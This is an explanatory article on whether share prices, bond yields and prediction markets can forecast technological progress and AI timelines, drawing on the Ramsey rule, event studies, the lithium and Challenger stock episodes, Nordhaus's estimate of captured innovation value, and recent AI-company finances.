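# Stock prices and other market prices as forecasts of technological progress, and what they can say about AI timelines

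## How a price can contain a forecast

A share, a bond or a betting contract is a claim on money that arrives later, so its price today depends on what traders expect. A drug company's share price, for example, moves with investors' views on whether its drug will work. In recent years some economists have tried to use financial prices in the same way to learn about artificial intelligence, especially AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. Prices appeal to them because a trader who acts on a wrong forecast loses money, whereas most people who publish timelines lose little by being wrong.

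The impact at issue is usually that of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or human prospects on the scale of the industrial revolution, through much faster growth or through catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, divide this into two cases that can be modeled. In the "aligned" case, AI does what people want and world product (the value of everything produced in a year) grows by more than 30% a year, doubling in under three years rather than the more than twenty-three it would take at 3%. In the "unaligned" case, humanity dies out. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use a lower threshold and count any AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, through either consumption or the risk of extinction.

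A timeline is usually a spread of probabilities over many years, and a price has to be compared with the whole spread. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, which Chow and his co-authors treat as a benchmark, had a median of 2050 but gave a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 20% chance that it would not come until after 2100. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040.

### Shares and bonds

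The owner of a share receives part of a firm's profits, year after year. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, so a buyer marks each future payment down before adding them all up, and the total is the present value. If the payments grow at a steady rate, the sum collapses into a short formula:

P = D/(r − g)

In the formula P = D/(r − g), P is the price, D is next year's payment per share, r is the discount rate (the yearly rate at which the buyer marks down future payments) and g is the yearly growth of the payments. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, with payments growing at 3% and a discount rate of 8%. The first payment is worth $4.63 today, the second is worth $4.42, and all the future payments together are worth 5/(0.08 − 0.03), or $100. About 62% of that $100 comes from payments more than ten years away, and 24% from payments more than thirty years away, which is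 why a share price can contain information about distant technology.

Now suppose investors learn of a technology that will raise the growth of the firm's payments from 3% to 4%. The price jumps to $125. But if the same technology also pushes the discount rate from 8% to 9%, the price goes straight back to $100, and someone who watched only the share would conclude that nothing had happened. Chow and his co-authors think share prices are a poor gauge of AI timelines partly for this reason: faster growth raises future profits and the discount rate together, and which effect wins depends on people's preferences. (The formula also fails once g reaches r, because the sum then has no limit, so nobody can simply put explosive growth into it.)

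A safe government bond is simpler to price than a share because it has no profits to forecast. A bond might pay $100 in thirty years, adjusted for inflation, and nothing before then. If it costs $55 today, the buyer earns 2% a year; if it costs $41, the buyer earns 3%. That yearly return is the yield, and it rises when the bond's price falls. On an inflation-protected bond, the yield is a real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation. In the United States, inflation-protected government bonds are called TIPS. The discount rate on a share is this safe rate plus a premium for risk, so a change in the safe rate also affects share prices.

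### The Ramsey rule

What sets the price of waiting? The standard answer in economics is the Ramsey rule, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put at the centre of the blog post from which their paper grew:

r = ρ + σg

In this equation, r is the safe real interest rate and g is consumption growth across the whole economy, not the growth of one firm's payments. The first term, ρ, is impatience, which includes both a preference for having things sooner and the chance of not being alive to enjoy them later. The post gives the example of a person who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct in a year and otherwise expects the same income as now. A $10 loan at zero interest costs that person only $5 in expectation, because half the time nobody is left to repay it. The person will want to borrow until the interest rate reaches 100%. If everyone thought this way, few would lend and the rate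 would have to rise.

The second term comes from consumption smoothing, people's preference for spreading their spending evenly over time. The smoothing parameter σ measures how strong this preference is. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to scrimp today, so they save less or borrow. When a whole society expects to be far richer, loans become scarce and interest rates rise. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, consumption growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

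That second number is so far outside experience that the rule looks very sensitive to expected growth, but it is also sensitive to σ, and economists disagree about σ's value. Chow and his co-authors report a range of 0.2 to 2 for its inverse, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which puts σ anywhere between 0.5 and 5. With growth at 30%, the implied interest rate is then between 16% and 151%.

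The simple rule also assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. If they are unsure, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. In one standard version of the model, the rule becomes r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V, where V is the variance of growth. With σ at 1, the extra term lowers the rate by only 0.02 percentage points if growth typically strays two points from its average, as in ordinary economies, but by two points if it typically strays twenty. News about AI could plausibly raise both expected growth, which raises the interest rate, and uncertainty about growth, which lowers it.

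### The efficient market hypothesis

Prices show what traders expect, but to treat a price as evidence about the world, one also needs a reason to think those expectations are well informed. The efficient market hypothesis offers such a reason. It holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls the extreme version of this "surely false", because it would require research and trading to cost nothing. He finds a weaker version sensible, in which traders act on information until the profit from doing so no longer covers the cost, and prices reflect the information they have acted on.

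As Chow and colleagues stress in their post, an efficient price can be wrong and usually is. The efficient market hypothesis implies only that there is no easy way to know whether the price is too high or too low.

A market price can also be an accurate forecast when the average trader's judgement is poor. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) analyses a small market that University of Iowa researchers opened in the 1988 US presidential election. The 192 participants put in about $25 each. A share in a candidate paid $2.50 multiplied by that candidate's share of the vote, so a price of $1.35 was a forecast of 54%. The traders showed substantial bias, of the kind that political scientists find when partisans judge their own side's chances. Yet the market's forecast of George Bush's winning margin was off by less than one percentage point,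 and it beat the opinion polls. Forsythe and colleagues attributed this to "marginal traders", a relatively unbiased group who kept buying and selling close to the going price. When a partisan overpays for a favourite, less biased traders can profit by selling, and their selling keeps the partisan from pushing the price up.

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors found similar evidence in a far larger data set, which covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading on the prediction market Polymarket between 2023 and 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that roughly 3% of the traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. In a City AM article about related research, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers writes that prediction markets had a success rate of 78% one day before companies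 announced their earnings, compared with 62% for the analysts.

But bets on elections and earnings announcements settle within months or days, so traders who are right profit quickly. A trader with a correct view of the 2040s might wait decades to profit, and so may never make the trades that would correct the price.

A deeper difficulty is what Fama named the joint-hypothesis problem. Nobody can check whether a price reflects information properly without a model of what the proper price would be, so every test of market efficiency is also a test of that model. Suppose an economist believes explosive growth is near and uses the Ramsey rule to calculate a real interest rate of 10%, while the rate in the bond market is 2%. Traders may have missed something, the economist's forecast may be wrong, or the Ramsey rule may be a bad description of how people save. The economist can't tell which from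 the gap alone. Fama found the same problem in the long swings of share prices, where irrational bubbles and rational changes in the return that investors demand look identical in the data.

Economists have found ways to partly address the problem. Moskowitz and Stambaugh tested pricing models using only information that was already a decade old, reasoning that even an inefficient market would have priced it in by then. The capital asset pricing model, in which a share earns a higher return only for moving more with the market as a whole, passed their test, while several more elaborate models in wide use failed. But their method needs old information, which doesn't exist for a technology that has not yet arrived.

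### Prices and probabilities

A market-implied probability is a probability calculated from a price. If a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 when an event happens, the event's market-implied probability is 20%. This differs from the probability traders believe whenever money is worth more to them in one outcome than in another. For example, a family may pay well over the expected loss to insure their home against a flood, because a dollar is worth more to them after a flood than in a dry year.

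*Market-Based Probabilities* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives the exact relation between market-based and believed probabilities. The market-based probability of an outcome is its believed probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, divided by the sum of these products over all outcomes so that the probabilities add up to one.

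Suppose traders believe there is a 20% chance of an AI boom that makes everyone four times richer and an 80% chance that incomes stay as they are. With σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to people who are four times richer. Multiplying each probability by the value of an extra dollar gives 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for the boom and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the ordinary future. Ignoring interest, the market-implied probability of the boom is therefore 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. An observer who took the price at face value would underestimate the probability traders assign to the boom by a factor of more than three. If the 20% chance is instead of a slump in which an extra dollar is worth twice as much as usual, the market-implied probability is 33%. A contract that pays out only if humanity is extinct is worth nothing, however likely traders think extinction is, because nobody would be alive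 to spend the money.

The distortion is slight for most events. For example, whether one oil company beats its earnings forecast barely changes how much people in general value a dollar. Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues have derived the conditions under which the prices of contracts on such events equal traders' subjective probabilities. Transformative AI is close to the worst case because, by definition, it changes how wealthy people are.

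Feldman and colleagues recommend market-implied probabilities to policymakers because of this weighting. They argue that a central bank ought to care more about outcomes in which households are short of money. They do not defend these probabilities as forecasts, and they accept that statistical models may forecast better. They also point out that very few people trade the options that would carry information about extreme outcomes, so the bank has to extrapolate to those outcomes.

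### Event studies

Much of the trouble comes from trying to interpret the level of a price. An event study looks at a change instead. It measures how prices move around a dated piece of news, compared with how they move otherwise. The quantity of interest is the abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the movement of the wider market does not explain. In the common version that MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes, it is

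AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where R is the share's return on the day, Rₘ is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. The researcher estimates α and β from an earlier stretch of trading, 120 days for example, and leaves out the event itself so that the news cannot contaminate the baseline. If a share with α of zero and β of 1.2 rises 5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 3.8%.

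MacKinlay's example covers 600 earnings announcements by thirty large American firms. He sorted them into good, bad and neutral news by comparing reported earnings with analysts' forecasts, because only the surprise should move the price.

Fama considers event studies the most direct evidence on market efficiency, and finds that they mostly support it. They largely avoid the joint-hypothesis problem because they cover such short periods. A share that earns 8% a year earns about 0.03% on a normal trading day, so over a day or two it hardly matters which model of normal returns the researcher picks. However, an event study shows only how far expectations moved, not where they stood beforehand. It also depends on no other important news regularly arriving on the same days, which Andrews and Farboodi have to assume when they study bond yields around the release of AI models.

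### From a price to a date

The price of each of these instruments contains a forecast of discounted payoffs but no date, and many different futures can produce the same price. Suppose that shareholders expect a single windfall from advanced AI and discount it at 8%. A payment of $10 in five years adds $6.81 to the share price today. A payment of $14.69 in ten years adds the same amount, as does a 50% chance of $20 in five years if investors do not mind risk. Someone who sees the extra $6.81 cannot tell whether investors expect AI soon, expect it to come later and be more lucrative, or think it may not come at all.

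Bonds do somewhat better because each one matures on a known day. But a thirty-year yield depends on how rich people expect to be after thirty years, not on how they get there. Growth of 5% every year leads to about the same place as 2% for a little over twenty-six years followed by 30% for the rest. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the Ramsey rule gives a thirty-year real rate of roughly 6% for both paths. Twenty-year yields would differ, at 6% for the first path and 3% for the second, but only if traders were certain of the path. If they instead spread their probabilities over many years when fast growth might begin, the yields become hard to tell apart again.

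To get from a yield to a timeline, a researcher has to assume how fast the economy would grow after transformative AI arrived, how likely the AI would be to kill everyone, and how strongly people smooth their consumption, and then work out which arrival probabilities fit the yield. Chow and colleagues used real interest rates in roughly this way to argue against short AI timelines, while conceding that the market's forecast can't be calculated exactly. A different model can even reverse the predicted effect of AI on interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) carries the abstract of a model in which people differ from one another, whereas the simple Ramsey model treats them as identical. When AI raises growth from 2% to 11% in the model with different people, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The Ramsey rule, with σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, would give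 a rate of 12%.

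## When prices have revealed technical facts, and what made that possible

Inferring an AI timeline from interest rates requires a chain of assumptions. In two well-known cases, share prices seem to have revealed a technical fact with far fewer assumptions, though the evidence for both is weaker than the usual accounts suggest. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian identified the secret fuel of the hydrogen bomb by comparing the shares of metal producers. In 1986, on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded, the shares of the company that made the faulty part fell furthest, months before a presidential commission found the fault. Chow and colleagues cite both cases as signs that markets can be "eerily good" at forecasting, and therefore as a reason to take the bond market seriously on AI timelines.

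### The fuel of the hydrogen bomb

Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military. The first American hydrogen bomb, tested in November 1952, ran on liquid deuterium, which has to be kept hundreds of degrees below zero. Weapons designers wanted a solid fuel that would make the bomb light enough for an aircraft to carry. RAND's economists asked which metal the new design needed, but the engineers refused to tell them. So Alchian looked up the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook, got their share prices from a broker, and saw that the price of one firm, the Lithium Corporation of America, had risen much more than the others. By his own account, he circulated a memo in January 1954, and RAND told him to withdraw it two days later. On 1 March, the United States tested a bomb with lithium fuel at Bikini Atoll, in the Castle Bravo test. It yielded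 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected.

RAND destroyed the memo, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt the comparison from prices in the Wall Street Journal. He left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse because they were too large and diversified for one metal to affect their share prices much. He also left out two other lithium producers, one of which, Foote Mineral, would have made a useful check. The table gives the remaining four firms' returns before and after the test, calculated from Newhard's prices.

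| Firm and metal | 31 Dec 1953 to 26 Feb 1954 (before the test) | 26 Feb to 30 Dec 1954 (after the test) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. (lithium) | +73% | +224% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corp. (beryllium) | +10% | +49% | +64% |
| American Smelting (thallium) | +2% | +57% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +84% | +62% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +5% | +36% | +43% |

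The often-repeated 461% is the rise in Lithium Corp.'s share price from $5.125 to $28.75 during 1954. About nine-tenths of that gain, in dollars, came after the end of January, so Alchian can't have seen the full rise when he wrote his memo. The first hydrogen bomb test was in 1952, but Chow and his co-authors date the rise to after "the first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954". The other three producers' shares all rose by more than 60% in 1954, though the paper describes them as flat. It also says there was no public information about lithium's use, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 January 1954 that lithium was "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb", and named Lithium Corp. as one of three producers. Popular Science had speculated about lithium in bombs as early as 1952.

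The rise Alchian could have seen was much smaller. Decades later he remembered the share climbing from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. In Newhard's data, it fell to a low of $3.50 in mid-September and ended the year at $5.125. It didn't pass $13 until 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test, so Alchian had probably mixed up the later gains with the earlier ones.

Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether the rise in late 1953 was more than noise. With January to July 1953 as the baseline, Lithium Corp.'s abnormal returns from August onwards added up to a statistically significant gain between mid-November and mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November. The result is fragile, though. It weakens if the baseline stops a month earlier. If the baseline also includes April to December 1954, the gain is mostly insignificant until the end of March 1954,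 after the test. (That longer baseline may itself contain effects of the bomb, as Struby points out, and a failure to find significance doesn't show that nothing happened.)

Ordinary business news could also explain the rise. On 30 November 1953 Lithium Corp. reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, compared with 3 cents a year before. Manufacturers of greases and ceramics were buying more lithium, and producers were struggling to keep up. The abnormal returns began shortly before the earnings report, which is equally consistent with traders having early word of the earnings and with traders knowing about the bomb. Newhard doubts that commercial news alone could explain the far larger rise in 1954, and considers that rise reasonable in hindsight because an arms race followed. The company's sales doubled in 1955 and again in 1956, but its profit fell from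 $298,000 in 1954 to $173,000 in 1955, and was only $366,000 in 1956. Investors can be right about a technology but wrong about the captured share, the part of its value that reaches the owners of the firms behind it.

The case is still some evidence that prices can reveal technical facts. In the two months before the test, lithium stood out sharply from the other metals, which was a good clue for someone with a short list of candidates.

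### The Challenger explosion

The space shuttle Challenger broke up at 11:39 on the morning of 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, tracked the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors trade by trade.

| Firm and role | Share of sales from NASA | Largest fall by 12:06 | Change over the day |
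|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol (booster rockets) | 18.2% | trading halted | −11.9% |
| Rockwell (shuttle and main engines) | 11.9% | −6.1% | −2.5% |
| Martin Marietta (external fuel tank) | 11.0% | −8.5% | −3.3% |
| Lockheed (ground support) | 8.5% | −5.1% | −2.1% |

Thiokol's fall was more than six times the standard deviation of its daily returns over the previous three months, while each of the other companies' falls was less than twice its own. The next day's New York Times reported that nobody had any ideas yet about the cause. In June the commission blamed the O-rings, rubber seals in Thiokol's boosters that had lost their resilience in the cold.

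Thiokol's fall stood out clearly from the other contractors' only by the end of the day. In the popular account, from James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* as quoted in *Crowds and market caps* (John Q, 2005), investors began selling the contractors' shares within minutes, hit Thiokol hardest, and were right. Maloney and Mulherin also argue that the market identified the firm at fault within minutes. Their evidence for that speed is mostly that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol at 11:52, because sellers so outnumbered buyers, while the other three went on trading. But when Thiokol next traded, at 12:36, it was down 6% from its price before the explosion, while Martin Marietta, which made the tank that the press suspected early on, was down 8%. Even at one o'clock the two were only a point apart.

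Maloney and Mulherin considered whether Thiokol simply had more to lose from a grounded shuttle. If each firm's shares had fallen in proportion to its sales to NASA, Thiokol's would have lost about 4.5%. They attribute the rest of its fall to blame for the accident, and show that the day's loss of $200 million in market value roughly matches what the accident later cost the company. But about $150 million of that cost is estimated lost profit on a contract that Thiokol chose not to bid for in 1988, and nobody could have calculated that figure on the day of the accident.

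They could not establish who, if anyone, had brought the information to the market. Some people certainly had it, since Thiokol's own engineers had recommended postponing that morning's launch because of the cold. A search of reported insider trades found none that day, and the nearest was a small sale four weeks later. Engineers didn't have to report their trades, so the search doesn't rule them out. The possible profits were small in any case. Together, the people who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided at most $114,000 in losses. A trader who knew the other three firms were not at fault, bought their shares as they fell and sold at the close would have made about 0.5%, less than the Dow's gain that day.

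Surowiecki's book, part of which appears online as *Chapter One, Part II* (2009), suggests instead that nobody may have had inside knowledge, and that many traders' scraps of information about the explosion added up to something close to the truth. The blog post *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016) suggests that the differences between the shares could be due to chance. It simulates four shares that receive the same shock and then drift at random, and finds that they can spread out much as the real ones did. Chance seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because Thiokol ended the day about nine points below the average of the other three, roughly five times its normal daily standard deviation, although shares do swing more than usual after a disaster.

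### The Columbia accident and the missing failures

The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, on Saturday 1 February 2003 nearly repeated the experiment. By then Alliant Techsystems owned the former Thiokol unit that made the boosters. An analyst quoted in CNN/Money's *Shuttle contractor stocks lower* (2003) put the shuttle at about 18% of Alliant's revenue, almost the same as NASA's share of Thiokol's in 1986. On Monday 3 February, Alliant fell 11.7%, according to *Shuttle disaster affects aerospace stocks* (2003), almost exactly as much as Thiokol had. Boeing and Lockheed Martin were down about 2% at midday.

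This time the boosters were not at fault. The investigators' summary, published by Spaceflight Now, traces the accident to foam that broke off the external tank and damaged the left wing. Lockheed Martin made the tank, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) report. So investors in 2003 either blamed the wrong company or sold shares in the booster maker because the company depended heavily on the shuttle. If they sold because of that dependence, much of the fall in Thiokol's stock in 1986 may have had the same cause, and the 4.5% estimate is too low.

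The comparison is imperfect because an investment bank downgraded Alliant that Monday, and Boeing and Lockheed Martin had grown so large that the shuttle mattered less to them. The three innocent contractors of 1986 were much better comparisons, since each depended on NASA at least 47% as much as Thiokol did, and none lost more than 28% as much. Blame probably added to Thiokol's fall, but given what happened after Columbia, it is hard to say how much. Some of the 1986 selling was certainly general. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues, 1996) found that NASA contractors as a group had a significantly negative abnormal return on the day of the Challenger accident.

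People retell the lithium and Challenger stories because the prices turned out to be right. Advisor Perspectives' *Which Crowd* (2013) asks how an investor could have known beforehand which crowd was wise in the Challenger case. With four candidate firms in each case, random guessing would pick the right firm both times once in sixteen tries. But someone who looked through twenty such events would expect about five correct picks by luck alone, and could write up the best two. Neither Newhard nor Maloney and Mulherin count the cases where prices picked the wrong firm. Maloney and Mulherin have a partial reply, which is that earlier research on airline crashes also found the stock market good at detecting fault, and a study of many crashes is harder to cherry-pick than a single accident.

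### Conditions for an informative price

Even with these doubts, the two cases suggest what has to be in place before a share price can reveal a technical fact:

1. *A listed firm with a large exposure.* Lithium Corp.'s sales were only $2.3 million in 1953, so orders for bomb fuel could transform it. The same orders would have been lost in DuPont's accounts.
2. *A fact that somebody already knows.* The Atomic Energy Commission had agreed to start producing lithium for possible use in bombs in 1951, and Thiokol's engineers knew about the O-rings. Unless someone has at least part of the answer, trading has nothing to pass on.
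3. *A payoff that comes soon.* Lithium Corp. rose 48% within about three weeks of the test. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated the O-ring problem in public two weeks after Challenger exploded.
4. *Comparison firms that are not exposed.* The other metal producers had no stake in lithium, and the other contractors shared the shuttle's troubles without sharing the blame. Without them, an observer would have seen only a share going up or down.
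5. *An outcome in which traders can enjoy their profits.* Lithium Corp.'s shareholders made money from a weapon that could have killed them, and could spend it because no nuclear war followed.

A forecast of transformative AI comes closest to meeting the condition on exposure, because some listed firms, especially chip makers, depend heavily on AI spending. But their shares would rise on the prospect of either transformative AI or a long, profitable boom in ordinary AI, so a rise would not by itself show that investors expect transformative AI soon. In the largest technology companies, a single advance may also be too small a part of the business to have a visible effect on the share price.

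Alchian's question was which metal the bomb used, and the Challenger question was which part had failed. Both had answers before anyone traded, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. A closer parallel is the size of the Castle Bravo explosion. The bomb's designers knew its fuel, but they badly underestimated the yield because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, so no insider could have sold the correct figure. Employees of AI companies know about models that the public hasn't seen, and some of that knowledge could affect prices. (Trading on it would be legally riskier than in 1954, when American courts had not yet barred trading on inside information.) But an unreleased model is only a piece of evidence about the arrival date. If Surowiecki is right, traders might combine many such pieces into a good forecast without any of them knowing the answer. The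 Columbia sell-off is a reason to be cautious about relying on that, because if investors were guessing at the cause, their combined guess was wrong.

The long wait for a payoff discourages bets on the 2040s. It matters less for short timelines, since someone who expects transformative AI in three years might profit quickly as other investors come to agree. But the profit would be worth little if the AI brought abundance, and nothing if it brought extinction.

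Comparison firms may be the hardest thing to find, because transformative AI would change the whole economy and affect every company in some way. If AI is moving the whole market, an event study that subtracts the market's movement also removes part of the signal. The problem is worse for real interest rates, because there is no second economy without AI whose rates could serve as a baseline. This weakens the support that Chow and his co-authors can draw from the two cases. Both depend on differences between one firm and similar firms, and an economy-wide interest rate offers no such comparison, so the argument from bonds needs other support.

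Share prices are better suited to narrower questions about AI. Suppose a large AI developer has secretly chosen a small listed company to supply the chips for its next data centre. People at both firms know about the deal, the orders will arrive within months, rival suppliers' shares provide a comparison, and the shareholders will be alive to spend their gains. An outsider who watched these shares, as Alchian watched those of metal producers, might well identify the supplier before the announcement.

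## How much of a technology's value reaches shareholders

The money from a secret supply contract goes to one firm and its owners, but the value of a whole technology spreads much more widely. Suppose a new sewing machine cuts the cost of making a coat from $100 to $40. If only one firm has the machine, it can sell coats at $99 and keep nearly all of the $60 saving. If rivals can buy or copy the machine, they undercut one another until a coat sells for little more than $40, and nearly all of the saving goes to people who buy coats. The machine changes the clothing trade in both cases, but it makes shareholders rich only in the first.

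### Nordhaus's estimate

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from NBER, the research organisation that published his paper, explains the method. When firms find cheaper ways to make things, the saving goes into lower prices or higher profits, and Nordhaus estimated how much went into each. He counted only "Schumpeterian" profits, those above the normal return for investing money and taking risks.

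His result depends mainly on his estimates that innovators captured about 7% of the gain to society in the first year, and that their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired, rivals imitated them and better products appeared.

The share-price formula P = D/(r − g) shows how those estimates lead to 2.2%. Take an innovation that is worth $100 a year to society for ever. At a discount rate of 9%, its present value is 100/0.09, or $1,111. The innovator receives $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, so g is −0.20 and the present value is 7/(0.09 + 0.20), or $24. That is 2.2% of $1,111. (The 9% here is simply the rate that reproduces Nordhaus's figure. At 5% the captured share would be 1.4%, because a lower rate gives more weight to the distant years, when society still benefits and the innovator no longer does.)

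The figure fits the profits that companies made, though it seems very low for an economy as inventive as America's. Over about forty years, the after-tax return on capital at American non-financial corporations averaged 5.9% a year, close to what the capital cost them. That left little room for extra profits from innovation, which Nordhaus estimated at 0.19% of the value of capital per year.

The 2.2% figure is an average, and the share varies widely between industries. A drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of its drug's value, while people who find ways to improve weather forecasts earn almost nothing from them because the knowledge is public. So 2.2% is a reasonable starting estimate when an investor knows nothing else about a new technology, but it is weak evidence about any particular one.

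Nordhaus also used his model to examine the technology boom of the late 1990s. In his example, productivity growth in computers, software and telecommunications jumps from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If firms could keep 90% of the gains, their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise by 2000. If they kept only the historical average share, the rise should have been $400 billion. Investors could therefore have been right about the technology but paid far too much because they overestimated how much of the gains firms would keep. Nordhaus suggests that this mistake may explain part of the bubble.

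### British railways in the 1840s

British investors had made a similar mistake 150 years earlier. By the early 1840s the first main lines had shown that trains could beat coaches and canals, and several paid dividends of about 10% a year. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, while promoters asked Parliament to approve thousands of miles of new line. Investors were right about the technology, as Britain's network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, and railways later carried most of the country's long-distance traffic. But by 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

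Many of the new lines competed with existing ones or served places with too little traffic to repay their cost. Passengers, and businesses that sent goods by rail, got a national network, much of it at the shareholders' expense. In 1844 Parliament also required companies to run daily trains at no more than a penny a mile. The same law allowed the government, after 21 years, to lower the fares of any new line earning 10% or more, or to buy new lines outright. Some of the investors' losses came from paying too much for shares in 1845, rather than from capturing a small share of the railways' value. Investors who had bought the early main lines in the 1830s did much better.

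### The stock market and the computer

Railway shares at least rose at first, but according to one theory, news of a great technology can make the whole stock market fall. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) proposed this theory in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* to explain the weak American market of the 1970s, and Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) developed it in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*. The total value of listed shares fell from more than a year's GDP in 1972 to 45% of GDP by 1974, and it stayed near that level for a decade.

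Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that investors had recognised by early 1973 that computers would transform business. The firms that would benefit were still private or did not yet exist. Microsoft, for example, was founded in 1975 and did not list its shares until 1986. The large listed firms had old equipment and managers who resisted change, and many adapted only when takeovers forced them to in the mid-1980s. The prospect of better computers therefore lowered the value of most of the shares that people could buy.

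*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the market's value climbed back to 132% of GDP by 1996, and that companies already trading in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. It also reports that between 1974 and 1982, shares in small companies did almost four times as well as the S&P 500, an index of large ones. These facts support the idea that new and small firms gained most from computers, but they don't show that anyone foresaw this in 1973.

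Two other findings bear more directly on foresight. The shares that fell most in 1973 and 1974 were in industries that relied heavily on information technology, and many service companies did worse than manufacturers. Households also saved less, though people who lose money on shares normally spend less. Jovanovic's explanation is that households expected to be richer later, because new wealth was forming in garages and other places the stock market did not measure.

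There are reasons to doubt that investors saw so far ahead. Greenwood and Jovanovic date the market's reaction to the late 1960s, before the first commercial microprocessor, whereas Hobijn and Jovanovic put it in 1973. Intel, which made that microprocessor, had been listed since 1971, so investors could already buy shares in at least one of the winners. Most of the fall in share prices came in late 1973 and 1974, just after the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973.

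The embargo could also explain the crash. Jovanovic rejects this explanation because energy was a small part of most firms' costs, and because share prices in industries that used a lot of oil did not fall further than others. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, confirm the second point but argue that the embargo lowered share prices in a different way. In their model, higher energy prices push firms to adopt energy-saving machinery, which makes their existing machinery obsolete. Firms with the most equipment to replace lose the most, whatever their energy bills were before the crisis. The model produces a 24% fall in the value of American companies relative to the cost of replacing their buildings and machines, about half of the actual fall.

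Manufacturing industries that later cut their energy costs the most tended to have lost more market value in the crash. The correlation was only 0.28, so differences in energy saving account for about 8% of the variation in losses.

In an earlier paper, *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, Peralta-Alva (2005) tested the computer explanation itself. In the model, learning that a better technology will arrive later does not lower the value of firms relative to their capital. The technology's arrival can halve this ratio, but only if investment doubles and the economy booms, whereas the American economy stagnated in the 1970s. When Peralta-Alva added the productivity slowdown that older industries suffered, the model fitted the wider economy but explained only a 20% fall in share values. The crash was also broad, with every major industry group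 losing at least 30% between 1972 and 1974.

Computers probably explain at most part of the crash. The theory still matters for AI because it describes how the whole market could fall as investors become more confident about a technology. If AI lets new companies replace today's listed banks, software firms and consultancies, expectations of rapid progress could lower the share prices of all three before the new companies exist.

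### Who would keep the gains from AI

How much of its technology's value an AI developer captures depends first on how easily customers can switch to a rival. Basil Halperin, one of Chow's co-authors, told Fortune in September 2026 that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the industry "kind of like Uber and Lyft", the ride-hailing firms, which earn money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

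Events since then fit that worry. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites people familiar with the company who say that OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled when GPT-6.2 had a weaker reception. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $17 billion, but its operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, so much of what its customers pay will go to its suppliers. Young companies often lose money while they grow, so none of this settles how profitable AI developers will eventually be.

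The companies that buy AI may keep some of the savings. But they have competitors too, and if every law firm can draft contracts at a tenth of the cost, the price of a contract will probably fall.

A developer could keep far more of the value if it got well ahead of its rivals, for instance if its own AI was speeding up its research. That is also when a government would have most reason to step in. In an appendix to their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues call it "extremely plausible" that a state would try to nationalise a private company that had built truly transformative AI, to share out the benefits. A milder form of state ownership was already under discussion in June 2026, when OpenAI was talking to the Trump administration about the government acquiring a stake, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, though nobody had disclosed the terms.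 The other shareholders would lose nothing if the government paid full price, but a free stake or a special tax would reduce what they receive.

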